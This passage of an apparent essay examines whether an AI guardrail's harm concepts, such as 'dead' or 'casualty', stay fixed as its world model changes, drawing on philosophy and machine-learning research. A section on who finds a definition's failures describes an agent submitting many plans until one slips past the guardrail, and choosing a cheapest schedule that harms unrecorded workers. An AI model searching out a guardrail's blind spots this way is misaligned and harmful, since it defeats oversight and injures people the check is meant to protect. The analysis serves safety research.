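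For simplicity, assume that "alive" and "dead" in the new model match the same states in the old one, and that patients in either state stay there for the period in question. The method then only has to map "suspended" to a mixture of the two. If it compares transitions alone, the best mixture is 0.7 alive and 0.3 dead, because that reproduces what happens to suspended patients. The harm value of "suspended" is then 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

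The figure of 0.3 is correct as the probability that a suspended patient will never wake up, but it does not settle whether suspension harms her. People would probably also ask whether she agreed to it, how long it lasts and what she will miss. A 70% chance of waking up would hardly excuse a man who had his business rival suspended for forty years. De Blanc's method ignores such judgements unless they affect the transitions or the observations. Doctors who debated brain death also weighed considerations that no transition matrix contains.

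The number also depends on the system's instruments. Suppose it gets a monitor that shows a pulse for living patients and none for dead or suspended ones. The observation term now favours treating "suspended" as "dead", and the weight with the smallest total divergence rises from 0.3 to 0.65, even though the patients haven't changed.

A shift of that size can reverse a guardrail's decision. Suppose a surgeon asks for a plan to suspend a patient for a week, and H is "the patient is dead tomorrow". Without the plan, the probability of H is 25%. If the system treats the weight on "dead" as the probability that H is true of a suspended patient, a weight of 0.3 raises the log-odds of H by 0.25. That is below the guardrail's threshold of 1, so it releases the plan. With a weight of 0.65, the rise is 1.72 and the guardrail withholds the plan, so the decision depends on whether the system has a pulse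 monitor.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it covers only certain models and would take too much computation for large ones. He left open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states vary continuously. He also questioned whether to separate uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model, as his method does. An alternative would be a single model in which people assign values to some states and the agent generalises to the rest. He recommended studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, which might supply information that the number 0.3 leaves out.

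Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when a more detailed model offers several natural ways to extend a concept, which agree about old cases but disagree about new ones. For example, the usual tests for "dead" disagree about a suspended patient, who has no pulse or brain activity but whom doctors may still revive. Armstrong proposes that a system should become more cautious or ask people when a concept splinters. For a guardrail, this seems better than de Blanc's average, because an average of 0.3 could mean either a risk of death or a dispute about what "dead" means.

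Armstrong also warns against carrying a concept forward one small step at a time. Suppose a system's first model tracks only pulses. In a new ward, it can only interpret "dead" as "no pulse". When the system later learns to track brain activity too, it may keep that rule, although "no brain activity" would have fitted the original cases equally well. The system should therefore compare each new model directly with the situation in which people first gave their labels.

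Armstrong's proposal depends on an unfinished definition of "natural". If every possible extension counted, each concept would splinter at once, since somebody could always define "dead" to exclude one particular patient. He wants to count only extensions that are simple to state, but leaves open how to measure simplicity and how much disagreement is too much.

### How a Predictor's categories can shift

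New data only move a Predictor's posterior weight between causal models, so it never has to swap one ontology for another at a single moment.

Shifting weight between models can still change what a harm word covers. Suppose one causal model counts anyone without a pulse as dead, while another has a separate state for patients suspended by cooling and counts them as alive. The models start with 90% and 10% of the weight, so the probability that a suspended patient "is dead" is 0.9. A revival is then observed that was 50 times as likely under the second model. The odds between the models go from 9:1 to 9:50, and the probability that the patient "is dead" falls to about 0.15. The revival was evidence about how bodies recover, but it also changed how the word "dead" is applied, because the model that better predicted recovery uses a different rule for the word.

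This doesn't require retraining, because a query's context can contain new evidence, and an ideal Predictor would take that evidence into account when it weighs the models for that query. The probability would change in the ordinary way, and nothing would indicate that what "dead" covers had changed. A designer who wanted a warning would have to build a separate check for splintering.

Retraining on more data may also change how the network organises its internal variables. The wording of H would stay the same, but a designer who had checked the old network would need to check the new one. Such changes may be common. According to Arbital, a realistic diamond-maker would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. Likewise, a Predictor might find a better way to forecast hospital admissions and reorganise its variables for injuries, even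 if medicine had not changed.

Small shifts may be the most dangerous because they are hard to notice. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, reproduces Armstrong's ranking of what a crisis could do to an agent's goal. Armstrong rated the danger low if the goal became too scrambled for the agent to act on, and highest if the crisis added a lot of noise that people would find difficult to detect. For example, people might not notice that a guardrail had stopped counting a few kinds of injury, though they would soon notice if it refused every request.

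### Who finds the cases where the definition fails

The diamond machine is dangerous because it searches for whatever scores highest under its definition, and a flawed definition often gives its highest scores to something nobody wanted. A Predictor without goals has no reason to search for such cases or to tamper with its camera to make a forecast come true. If its variable for "injury" were wrong in one unusual kind of case, and requests arrived at random, users would rarely run into the error.

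However, users and agents do not send requests at random. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one in every 1,000 harmful plans of some kind. A single such plan has a 0.1% chance of getting through. An agent can improve its odds by submitting many different plans, without knowing why any of them would pass. If the errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with 5,000 plans the chance exceeds 99%.

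A guardrail's error can lead to harm that nobody wants. An agent might be asked to find the cheapest venting schedule that a factory's guardrail allows. Safe schedules cost more because they need filters or shorter production runs. The guardrail blocks cheap schedules that would send vapour towards the offices, where people would report their injuries, but it passes those that would send vapour towards the workers sleeping next door, whose injuries nobody would record. Because the agent picks the cheapest schedule that passes, it will always choose one that harms these workers, even if such schedules make up a small share of the total.

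Bengio and colleagues' design limits total risk over a whole deployment, but that would not catch the schedule either. The Predictor estimates almost no risk for a plan whose harm it misreads, so the plan adds almost nothing to the total. Operators could limit resubmissions or investigate anyone whose plans are refused many times. These measures would help against a user who keeps trying, but less against an agent that has learned what the guardrail tends to accept and does most of its searching before it submits anything.

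### Whether labels can supply the missing boundary

Designers might hope to correct an AI's misreading of a word by labelling cases that people can judge with certainty, such as obvious injuries and non-injuries, and letting a learning method extend the labels to harder cases. Some alignment researchers doubt that any automatic method could do this safely from a limited set of clear cases.

They set two conditions for such a method. It must never answer "yes, this is safe" when the true answer is no, and it must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people labelled. Designers could then add the newly approved cases to the labelled set and run the method again. If they could always repeat this step, they would eventually have correct answers for every case, including those where the answer depends on what people value. But the original labels contained no information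 about values, so the researchers ask where that information could have come from.

They illustrate the worry with an operation that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the mirrored dog's body could not use any food on Earth. The dog would pass every ordinary health check and then starve. A method that had learned to judge health only from normal dogs might well label it healthy. By contrast, moving or rotating a dog does it no harm, and a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. The researchers conclude that a method would need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds to identify which changes matter and when to stop extending the labels. They acknowledge that they have not proved this impossible, or shown that the repeated process would ever reach its end point.

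Critics deny that labeling more cases each round must eventually label every case. The set of labeled cases can keep growing without ever including them all, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... keeps growing but never passes 1. The method might extend the labels only to cases that follow fairly directly from the originals. Critics also point out that the argument assumes designers can always find another model that helps with the remaining cases. That is plausible if those cases are hard to observe, but much less plausible if people have not decided what the answer should be.

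Another reply is to let the method return "ambiguous" for some cases. A planner who wants to keep a diamond safe doesn't need to know whether it still exists after someone has taken it apart and rebuilt it atom by atom. She can choose a plan that leaves it untouched in its vault. The researchers answer that recognising an ambiguous case also requires knowing what people value. The mirror-image dog supports them, because the case would look clear to anyone who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules.

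The argument is convincing if a system learns only from labels. No number of correctly labelled patients from before the invention of cooling would determine how to label a suspended one. The argument is less convincing for a Predictor, which learns from far more than labels. Its data would include veterinary textbooks and pet owners' complaints, from which it could learn that people want their dogs to be able to eat, though it might still fail to use this knowledge when it interprets "healthy". The argument's first condition also forbids any error, whereas a guardrail deals in probabilities and can tolerate an occasional error as long as nobody is searching for the errors.

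### One problem or several

Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is a family of problems that need different methods. He distinguishes changes in a model's level of detail from changes in context.

Some changes in a model's level of detail are easy to handle because a law connects the old term with the new ones. Physicists can translate statements about heat into statements about moving molecules. A harm predicate about unsafe drinking water could be translated in the same way if the model began to track individual chemicals. Translation is harder when many different conditions count as the same thing. People and chimpanzees can both feel pain, for example, although their brains differ. Similarly, "injury" covers burns, crushed lungs and poisonings, which have little in common physically, so a variable that covered only the known mechanisms could miss the effects of a new toxin.

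Pärnpuu thinks the hardest cases are those in which no law connects the old concept with the new one. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, he gives the example of the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's, which changed the meaning of basic terms like "mass". He says an agent would need some understanding of the theories to make such a move, but he does not say what this understanding would consist of, so he gives designers little guidance.

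A change of context can cause problems even when the level of detail stays the same. Pärnpuu imagines an agent that drives people to work to promote economic growth. If the agent learned about the rest of the universe, it might conclude that one journey made practically no difference. A harm predicate about damage to "a significant share" of some resource could fail similarly if the system began to measure the share against the whole world instead of one city.

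Social concepts vary between places and periods. In some societies "person" did not cover slaves. Pärnpuu observes that people's language and behaviour show how they use such a word, but show nothing about undiscovered physics. This is encouraging for a Predictor, since most of its data is what people have said and written. But he warns that an AI that simply copied people's usage would copy their faults, and that a powerful AI could do far more damage with those faults than people do.

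He does not claim that the divisions are sharp. Most real cases involve more than one kind of change, and he thinks a general solution may exist, since human brains seem to cope with all of them. In practice, people can use the divisions to work out which kind of help a case needs. For a suspended patient, more medical data would improve a forecast of whether she will wake up, but people would still have to decide whether to count her as dead in the meantime.

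## When accurate prediction leaves meaning open

A Predictor could keep the same categories forever, correctly forecast everything anyone will observe, and still attach the word "casualty" to the wrong variable. Training shapes latent variables only according to how well they help predict the data, and quite different variables can help equally well.

### Two readings of "casualty"

Suppose a Predictor learns the word "casualty" from accident reports and is left with two readings. Under reading A, a casualty occurs when a person is injured or killed. Under reading B, a casualty occurs when the official register has an entry for an injury or death. The Predictor starts with a probability of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, perhaps because its data include register entries but not the injuries themselves.

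In an ordinary case, somebody breaks a leg, a clerk enters it in the register, and a reporter writes that there was a casualty. Like the accurate records in the 2024 example of actual and recorded harm, this doesn't change the odds between readings A and B. Now suppose the register misses a farmer who lost a hand. Surveyors going house to house find him and write that the register missed a casualty. If they are reliable, the probability that they would call him a casualty is 0.99 under A and 0.01 under B.

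```
odds of A to B = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each case

a million agreeing cases:   1/4 × 1 × 1 × ...   = 1/4     so P(A) = 0.20
one separating case:        1/4 × (0.99 / 0.01) = 99/4    so P(A) = 99/103 ≈ 0.96
```

This single case counts against reading B, which a million others could not do, but such cases are scarce because an unrecorded injury usually leaves little evidence. The surveyors' report is itself a record, though not an entry in the register. If reading B had been "somebody, somewhere, has recorded an injury", the report would have fitted it. Only general statements such as "most of the casualties went unrecorded" could then count against that reading.

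The two readings give different probabilities of a casualty when injuries go unrecorded. For example, a storm has cut off a valley and shut its register office, and a water company asks for a plan to open a dam's gates that night. Opening them brings a 5% chance of injuring someone but only a 0.1% chance that an injury reaches the register. Without the plan, both chances are 0.1%. With the original probabilities of 0.2 for reading A, which counts unregistered injuries, and 0.8 for the other reading, the probability of a casualty if the plan is released is 1.08%. After the surveyors' report, it is 4.8%. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 in log-odds withholds the plan in both cases, and would release it only if the probability of reading A fell below about 3.5%.

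One bad record could push it that low. If a newspaper that relied on the register had reported that the farmer's accident caused no casualties, and the Predictor treated this report as equally strong evidence, the odds of A to B would drop to 1 to 396. The estimated risk from opening the gates would be 0.11%, and the plan would go out.

### Models that no observation can tell apart

Statisticians call a latent variable non-identifiable if models that differ about it can give every possible observation the same probability. Suppose each accident report depends on two hidden numbers: s, how badly the victim was hurt, and t, how thoroughly local officials keep records. Both follow the same bell curve, centred on zero, and neither affects the other. Now define two new numbers:

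```
u = (s + t) / √2          v = (s − t) / √2
```

The variables u and v also follow that bell curve and are independent. A second model can start from u and v, calculate s and t, and generate the same reports with the same probabilities, so no dataset could be evidence for one model over the other. A designer who found u inside the second model might notice that it rises with the severity of injuries and label it "severity". But for a terrible injury in a district with very poor records, s might be 2 and t might be −2, so u would be 0, the value for an average accident.

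Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can reliably recover separate underlying factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. Their theorem applies to any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, not just those that follow a bell curve. Such variables can always be transformed into a new set with the same distribution, in which every new variable depends on all of the old ones. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a representation that separates the variables in one set must then mix those in the other. In experiments, Locatello and colleagues found that training methods produced the properties their designers had built into them, but that picking out the well-separated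 models seemed to require labels.

Researchers have since found conditions that rule out such mixtures. One family of results requires that the data also include something like the time or place of each case, and that the hidden variables' distributions change enough across times or places. Accident reports from many districts might meet these conditions if some districts have dangerous factories and others have careless clerks. These proofs usually assume that the hidden variables are independent within each district, which would be false if the most dangerous factories also refused to let clerks in.

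Even a successful recovery returns the variables in no particular order and leaves their scales undetermined. To define a harm predicate, a designer therefore still has to identify which variable represents severity and decide where "severe" begins.

### Models that leave something out

The impossibility result concerns models that fit the data perfectly. Real models often can't do this because they leave out something that affects the data. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities, and mis-specified if no setting does.

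He illustrates the difference by fitting a straight line to the curve y = x². The best line has a slope of 1 for x from 0 to 1 and a slope of 5 for x from 2 to 3, so no single slope is the "true" one. Collecting more points between 0 and 1 would only make the estimate of 1 more precise.

A latent variable can have a true value even when the model is wrong, which makes the error easier to miss. Steinhardt considers a model that infers how much shoppers value each drink from what they buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the model has no data on temperature, so it might attribute the preference to something else that correlates with warm weather, or become less certain about what everyone likes. Its sales forecasts could remain good even if its "utility" variable no longer matched what shoppers want. He calls it a "notational sleight of hand" to assume that a variable represents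 utility because it is named "utility".

The same could happen to a model that infers injuries from hospital visits but has no variable for distance. People in remote villages go to hospital less often, so the model would infer that they are injured less often. It might forecast each village's hospital visits accurately and still estimate that moving dangerous work to the remotest village would prevent injuries.

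Economists routinely face this problem. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) treats misspecification as normal in models that must satisfy more constraints than they have free parameters. When such a model is wrong, no parameter values satisfy every constraint, and each estimation method compromises differently. The methods then measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity with different precision. Similarly, a Predictor's variable for "injury" might have to explain hospital visits, insurance claims and news stories at once. If no single variable in the model could explain all three, the mix of training data would determine which one the "injury" variable followed most closely. Adding a large archive of insurance claims could then change what H covers even if its wording stayed the same.

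A commenter on Steinhardt's post objects that a capable Bayesian system would not stay with a straight line, because it would consider other curves and soon find the right one. This applies to the ideal Predictor, whose prior covers every program, but the trained network only approximates that ideal. However, a wider range of models also contains more sets of models that no observation can tell apart, so widening the range reduces misspecification but worsens non-identifiability.

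Steinhardt suggests judging a latent variable by whether it supports good predictions in many counterfactual situations, not just those in the training data. Any feature of the variable that would make a measurable difference in one of these situations would then have to match reality. For "casualty", the valley without a register would be a good test, especially if someone could go there afterwards and count the injured. Steinhardt admits it is unclear how to train a system this way, since nobody observes the counterfactuals.

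### Agreement about everything observable

Bayesians have a standard answer to the worry that conclusions depend on the prior. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, people who start with different priors and see the same data will end up agreeing. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out the theorem and its proof. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities over an endless series of observations, and E any event in that series.

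```
If P(E) = 0 implies Q(E) = 0 for every E, then

   dₙ = largest value of | P(E | x₁, ..., xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, ..., xₙ) |  →  0

with probability 1 according to Q
```

If P gives positive probability to every event that Q does, the largest gap between their forecasts shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. This applies to forecasts of the whole future series, not just the next observation.

QuantEcon illustrates merging with a coin. A sceptic initially gives heads an 11% chance and an optimist gives it 89%. After 600 simulated flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next flip are about one percentage point apart, and dₙ has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. (Strictly, a different theorem covers a coin with one fixed bias.) Merging can fail when the condition isn't met. If one person were certain that the coin lands heads exactly half the time and the other were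 certain that it does so 60% of the time, neither would ever change their forecast, and dₙ would stay at 1.

The theorem requires E to be an event in the series of observations, and this restriction matters for harm words. Suppose two systems make identical forecasts of every newspaper report, register entry and hospital bill, but one uses reading A of "casualty" and the other uses reading B. Their dₙ is zero from the first day, yet they still disagree about whether there were casualties in the valley. *Natural Latents* starts from the same possibility, that two agents can share all their predictions and have different latent variables. The theorem would cover the disagreement if designers made "there was a casualty" an observation, but that works only where somebody can reliably observe whether there was one.

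### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's laws

None of this shows that trained networks end up with the wrong variables. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence in planetary motion, where everyone agrees on the right ones. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from masses and a force of gravity, which also explained much else.

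The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of positions, recorded either a week or six months apart. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Next they tested how the network extrapolated from a little new information. They made 100 small datasets that paired points on orbits with numbers calculated from the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. A network that relied on the Newtonian state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. But the copies often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

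They also trained the network to predict the force of gravity. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. Using thousands of simulated systems, they searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The task was feasible, because the same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that had the true state and looked up the two most similar known cases.

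An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that networks may learn enough about the board to predict legal moves without learning the whole board. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on sequences of moves, and the networks' top choices were legal almost every time. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with the correct set of legal next moves. The networks also had more trouble telling two boards apart if the same moves were legal on both. On a scale from 0 (no better than an uninformative guess) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for other pairs. Reading B of "casualty" would be similar, since it keeps the distinctions needed to predict what people will write and drops the rest.

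Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the original network's input format. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols and only partly learned which ones stood for neighbouring places. The researchers instead gave transformers continuous coordinates, added noise during training to stop small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions a network could use. They then measured how accurately a linear formula could recover physical quantities from each network's internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

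| Past positions available | Force of gravity | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two past positions, the network computed something very close to Newton's force, and given 100, it fitted ellipses as Kepler had. The longer history also gave better forecasts, so a designer choosing by accuracy would have picked the network whose variables were less Newtonian.

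Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test itself is at fault, because retraining a network to predict forces can destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to detect. They report recovering the inverse-square law by leaving the network unchanged and fitting only a linear readout. In their replication, retraining made the network discard speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and rely on constants such as mass. This is consistent with three of the five strange formulas, which contain a mass but no distance.

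If they are right, the 2025 study is weaker evidence that the network lacked Newtonian variables, but it is still evidence that the network did not rely on them when it learned a new task. Vafa and colleagues had avoided readouts because several different quantities may be readable from a network, and a readout does not show which of them the network uses. Similarly, a designer who found a readable variable for injuries in a Predictor would still have to show that its answer to "is there a casualty?" depends on that variable.

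Later work supports treating these questions separately. Christou, Kar and colleagues improved a planetary model's forecasts by also training it to report angular momentum, but found that better readouts of physical quantities do not automatically make long forecasts more reliable (*Where Structure Enters a World Model*, 2026). *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compares three systems that learn internal models for control tasks. High reward did not guarantee that a system's internal model behaved like its environment, particularly when the system learned from images.

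The orbit networks were trained only on coordinates, whereas a Predictor would also be trained on physics textbooks, so the results apply to it only loosely. Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, language models whose training data presumably included plenty about gravity. The researchers gave each model ten force values from each of five solar systems, without saying what the numbers were, and the models mostly predicted the rest badly. The test was small, and newer models have replaced all three.

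### Grue and the limits of evidence

A single unrecorded injury can distinguish reading B from its rival, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman described rivals that no existing evidence can distinguish. In his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he invented the word "grue". Given a future date, such as the start of 2030, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

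1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. By definition, every one of those emeralds is also grue.
3. If observed cases support a generalisation purely because of its logical form, they support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green".
4. The two generalisations make incompatible predictions about emeralds that nobody examines until after 2030, so the evidence supports both predictions equally.

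Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, so most people reject the condition in step 3. They then have to say what, besides form, makes "green" a better word than "grue". Goodman argued that they can't just point to the date in the definition of "grue", because which definitions mention a date depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" is defined like "grue", but with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, and would think "green" was the word whose definition needed a date.

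A harm word can have the same kind of rival interpretation. For example, "casualty" could mean anyone hurt by a technology that existed in 2026, or anyone hurt by a newer technology whose injury is recorded in the register. No event before 2027 could count against this reading, but designers would most want a guardrail to work for new technologies.

Goodman's solution was that people are right to extend words that have a long record of use in successful predictions. He called such words entrenched. Philosophers have complained that this makes good reasoning depend on linguistic habit. The solution is more attractive for a Predictor, because its data are full of human habits, and people never talk as if a new machine changed what it means to be hurt. Habit gives much less guidance about a case that nobody has talked about, such as the first patient suspended by cooling.

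### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam drew a more radical conclusion in work from the late 1970s and early 1980s. His model-theoretic argument concerns how any word comes to refer to something.

1. Suppose someone has an ideal theory, which is consistent and correctly predicts every observation that anyone could make.
2. Results in mathematical logic show that many different interpretations, which assign things to its names and sets of things to its predicates, make every sentence of the theory true.
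3. To single out one interpretation as intended, someone would have to add a constraint, such as "'casualty' refers to whatever causes people to use the word".
4. But this constraint is one more sentence, so it joins the theory, and words such as "causes" are open to reinterpretation too.
5. Nothing therefore fixes what the words of the theory refer to.

The simplest way to build a rival interpretation is to reassign what names and predicates apply to. Suppose a ward has three patients, Ana, Ben and Cara, and only Ana is injured. Let "Ana" refer to Ben, "Ben" to Cara and "Cara" to Ana, and let "injured" apply only to Ben. "Ana is injured" is still true, and "Ben is injured" and "Cara is injured" are still false. One can adjust every other predicate in the same way, so that no sentence changes its truth value. Checking whether a model's sentences are consistent with each other would therefore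 never distinguish the two interpretations.

This kind of shuffle is harmless for a guardrail, though, because the guardrail uses only the probability of the sentence H, which doesn't change if every sentence keeps its truth value. Reading B is dangerous because it makes "there was a casualty in the valley" false when the intended reading makes it true. Putnam's argument matters in practice where the theory and the observations leave a sentence undecided, because some interpretations then make it true and others make it false. Sentences about unrecorded injuries could be undecided in this way.

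### Lewis's natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam in 1983 and 1984 by rejecting step 4. He argued that a constraint limits reference because the correct interpretation has to satisfy it, not because the theory states it. Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble each other, and that a word refers to the more natural candidate unless usage favors a different one. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not, so on this view "green" refers to green things rather than grue ones.

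He took the most natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms have to be. By this standard, "injured" is more natural than "injured and in the register", because defining the longer phrase requires defining "injured" and also explaining what it is to be in the register. This gives a reason to prefer reading A that does not depend on anyone's habits, though it will not persuade philosophers who doubt that the world comes with a ranking of properties.

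Naturalness is a weaker guide to the meaning of words that people have shaped to their own purposes. "Tissue damage" is probably a more natural category than "injury", but it includes a surgeon's incision and leaves out the three patients whose speech implants lost their settings. Lewis allowed usage to outweigh naturalness, so he would not have had to accept "tissue damage" as the meaning of "injury". The two are hardest to weigh against each other in new cases, where there is no usage yet.

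### Whether a simplicity prior can do the same work

A Predictor has no access to Lewis's ranking, but its prior gives higher probability to accounts with shorter descriptions, which might serve as a substitute. In the usual form of such a prior, each extra bit of description halves the probability. The starting values of 0.8 for reading B and 0.2 for reading A would then mean that B's description was two bits shorter than A's.

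Description length depends on the language, as Goodman's "grue" example illustrates. Reading B might be shorter in a language with a basic term for register entries, while reading A would be shorter in one with a basic term for injuries. A well-known mathematical result limits this effect. A program can translate between any two general-purpose programming languages, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions of anything in the two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the translator. Because this difference is bounded, enough evidence will outweigh it.

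However, the evidence has to come from cases where the readings differ. A handicap of 20 bits puts the odds against A at about a million to one. Three independent cases as reliable as the surveyors' report would bring A roughly level with B, and a fourth would take it to 99%. No case can separate a grue-like reading from its rival before the date arrives, so until then only the prior can favor one over the other.

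Simplicity gives a Predictor good reason to represent injuries. Bengio and colleagues argue that one fact about the world can explain what people say in many contexts, whereas a variable for the statements has to account for each context separately. A model without injuries would need separate explanations for the register entry, the ambulance and the limp. But a model that contains both injuries and register entries still has to attach "casualty" to one of them, and either choice may take only a few bits to specify. Most of the simplicity gained by representing injuries therefore does not help determine what the word means. The 2026 proposal for solving this problem is semantic anchoring, which ties a word to its paraphrases and consequences across the data.

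A trained network's description language depends partly on how the network is designed. Liu and colleagues got either Newton's variables or Kepler's from the same kind of orbits by changing how much of the past a network could see. Designers might hope to find a similar choice that favours injuries over register entries. The result would be harder to check, because there is no formula for an injury, whereas Liu and colleagues knew exactly what force to look for.

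## Natural latents and shared concepts of harm

Designers might not need a formula for an injury if the structure of the world leads every good model to the same concepts. Someone who hears that a stranger has broken his leg can predict how he will walk, what his X-ray will show and how long he will be off work, without knowing the position of any bone cell. Wentworth proposes in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that most human concepts are short summaries of this kind, which keep the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and that many different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same ones. If he is right, a Predictor would have a variable for injuries for the same reason that people have a word for them.

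*Natural Latents*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell in 2025, points out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they hear it. The paper then gives conditions under which one model's concept must be recoverable from another's.

### Mediation and redundancy

A natural latent is a latent variable that meets two conditions relative to some set of observations. Mediation means that the observations are independent of each other once the latent's value is known. Redundancy means that each observation is enough, on its own, to work out that value. For a latent Λ and two observations X₁ and X₂:

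```
Mediation:     P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy:    entropy(Λ | X₁) = 0   and   entropy(Λ | X₂) = 0
```

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy before anyone sees the result, and something known with certainty has 0.

Suppose a die is either fair or loaded so that a third of its throws are sixes, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Somebody throws it 500 times in the morning and 500 times in the afternoon. Many sixes in the morning are a reason to expect many in the afternoon, but only because they suggest that the die is loaded. Anyone who knew whether the die was loaded would learn nothing about the afternoon's throws from the morning's, so mediation holds. Redundancy very nearly holds too. A fair die gives about 83 sixes in a batch and a loaded one about 167, so either batch leaves less than 0.0001 bits of the original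 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the die is loaded.

A single throw, however, leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether the die is loaded. This variable is therefore a natural latent over large batches of throws but not over individual throws, which is why Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large batches.

Some observations have no useful natural latent, no matter how they are grouped. Fathers' and sons' heights are correlated, and shared genes explain much of the correlation, but nobody can determine a man's genes from his height. An exact natural latent exists only if some feature of one observation always matches a feature of the other, and the observations are independent once that shared feature is known.

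### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns two Bayesian reasoners, Alice and Bob, who may have very different models. It assumes that they divide what they see into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, give the same probabilities to every combination of the two, and each use a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Her latent is a function of Bob's if anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

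The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly.

1. Fix Bob's latent at any one value. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent.
2. By redundancy, Alice's latent can be calculated from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two calculations always agree.
3. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows just one value of Alice's.
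4. For the converse, Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well, and this is what redundancy requires.

Steps 1 to 3 do not use the assumption that Alice's latent satisfies mediation. If "injury" is redundant across two sets of records, it can be worked out from any latent that fully explains the link between them, even if "injury" does not fully explain that link. Redundancy is therefore the condition for a designer to check.

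Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this:

```
entropy(Alice's latent | Bob's latent)  ≤  ε_med + 2 · ε_red
```

Here ε_med is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the observations are from being independent given Bob's latent, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing either observation alone.

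Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000. Alice's latent is the side that came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the coin's chance of heads. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, so by the theorem Bob's leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about three percentage points of one half. For those coins, knowing Bob's latent hardly helps to predict Alice's. A small average error can hide a few cases in which the translation fails completely, and those may be the cases where a guardrail is needed most.

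The guarantee is also limited, because Bob can satisfy it by memorising X₁. A Predictor that stored every hospital note word for word would contain enough information to work out who was injured, but it might have no variable for injuries. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents explicitly, since a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the link between the observations. They offer this intuition without proof. They also acknowledge that two reasoners would still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

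### Injuries with many traces and with few

A broken leg shows up in an X-ray, in the patient's walk and in her account of the accident. Any one of these would usually establish that she was injured, so "injured" comes close to satisfying redundancy.

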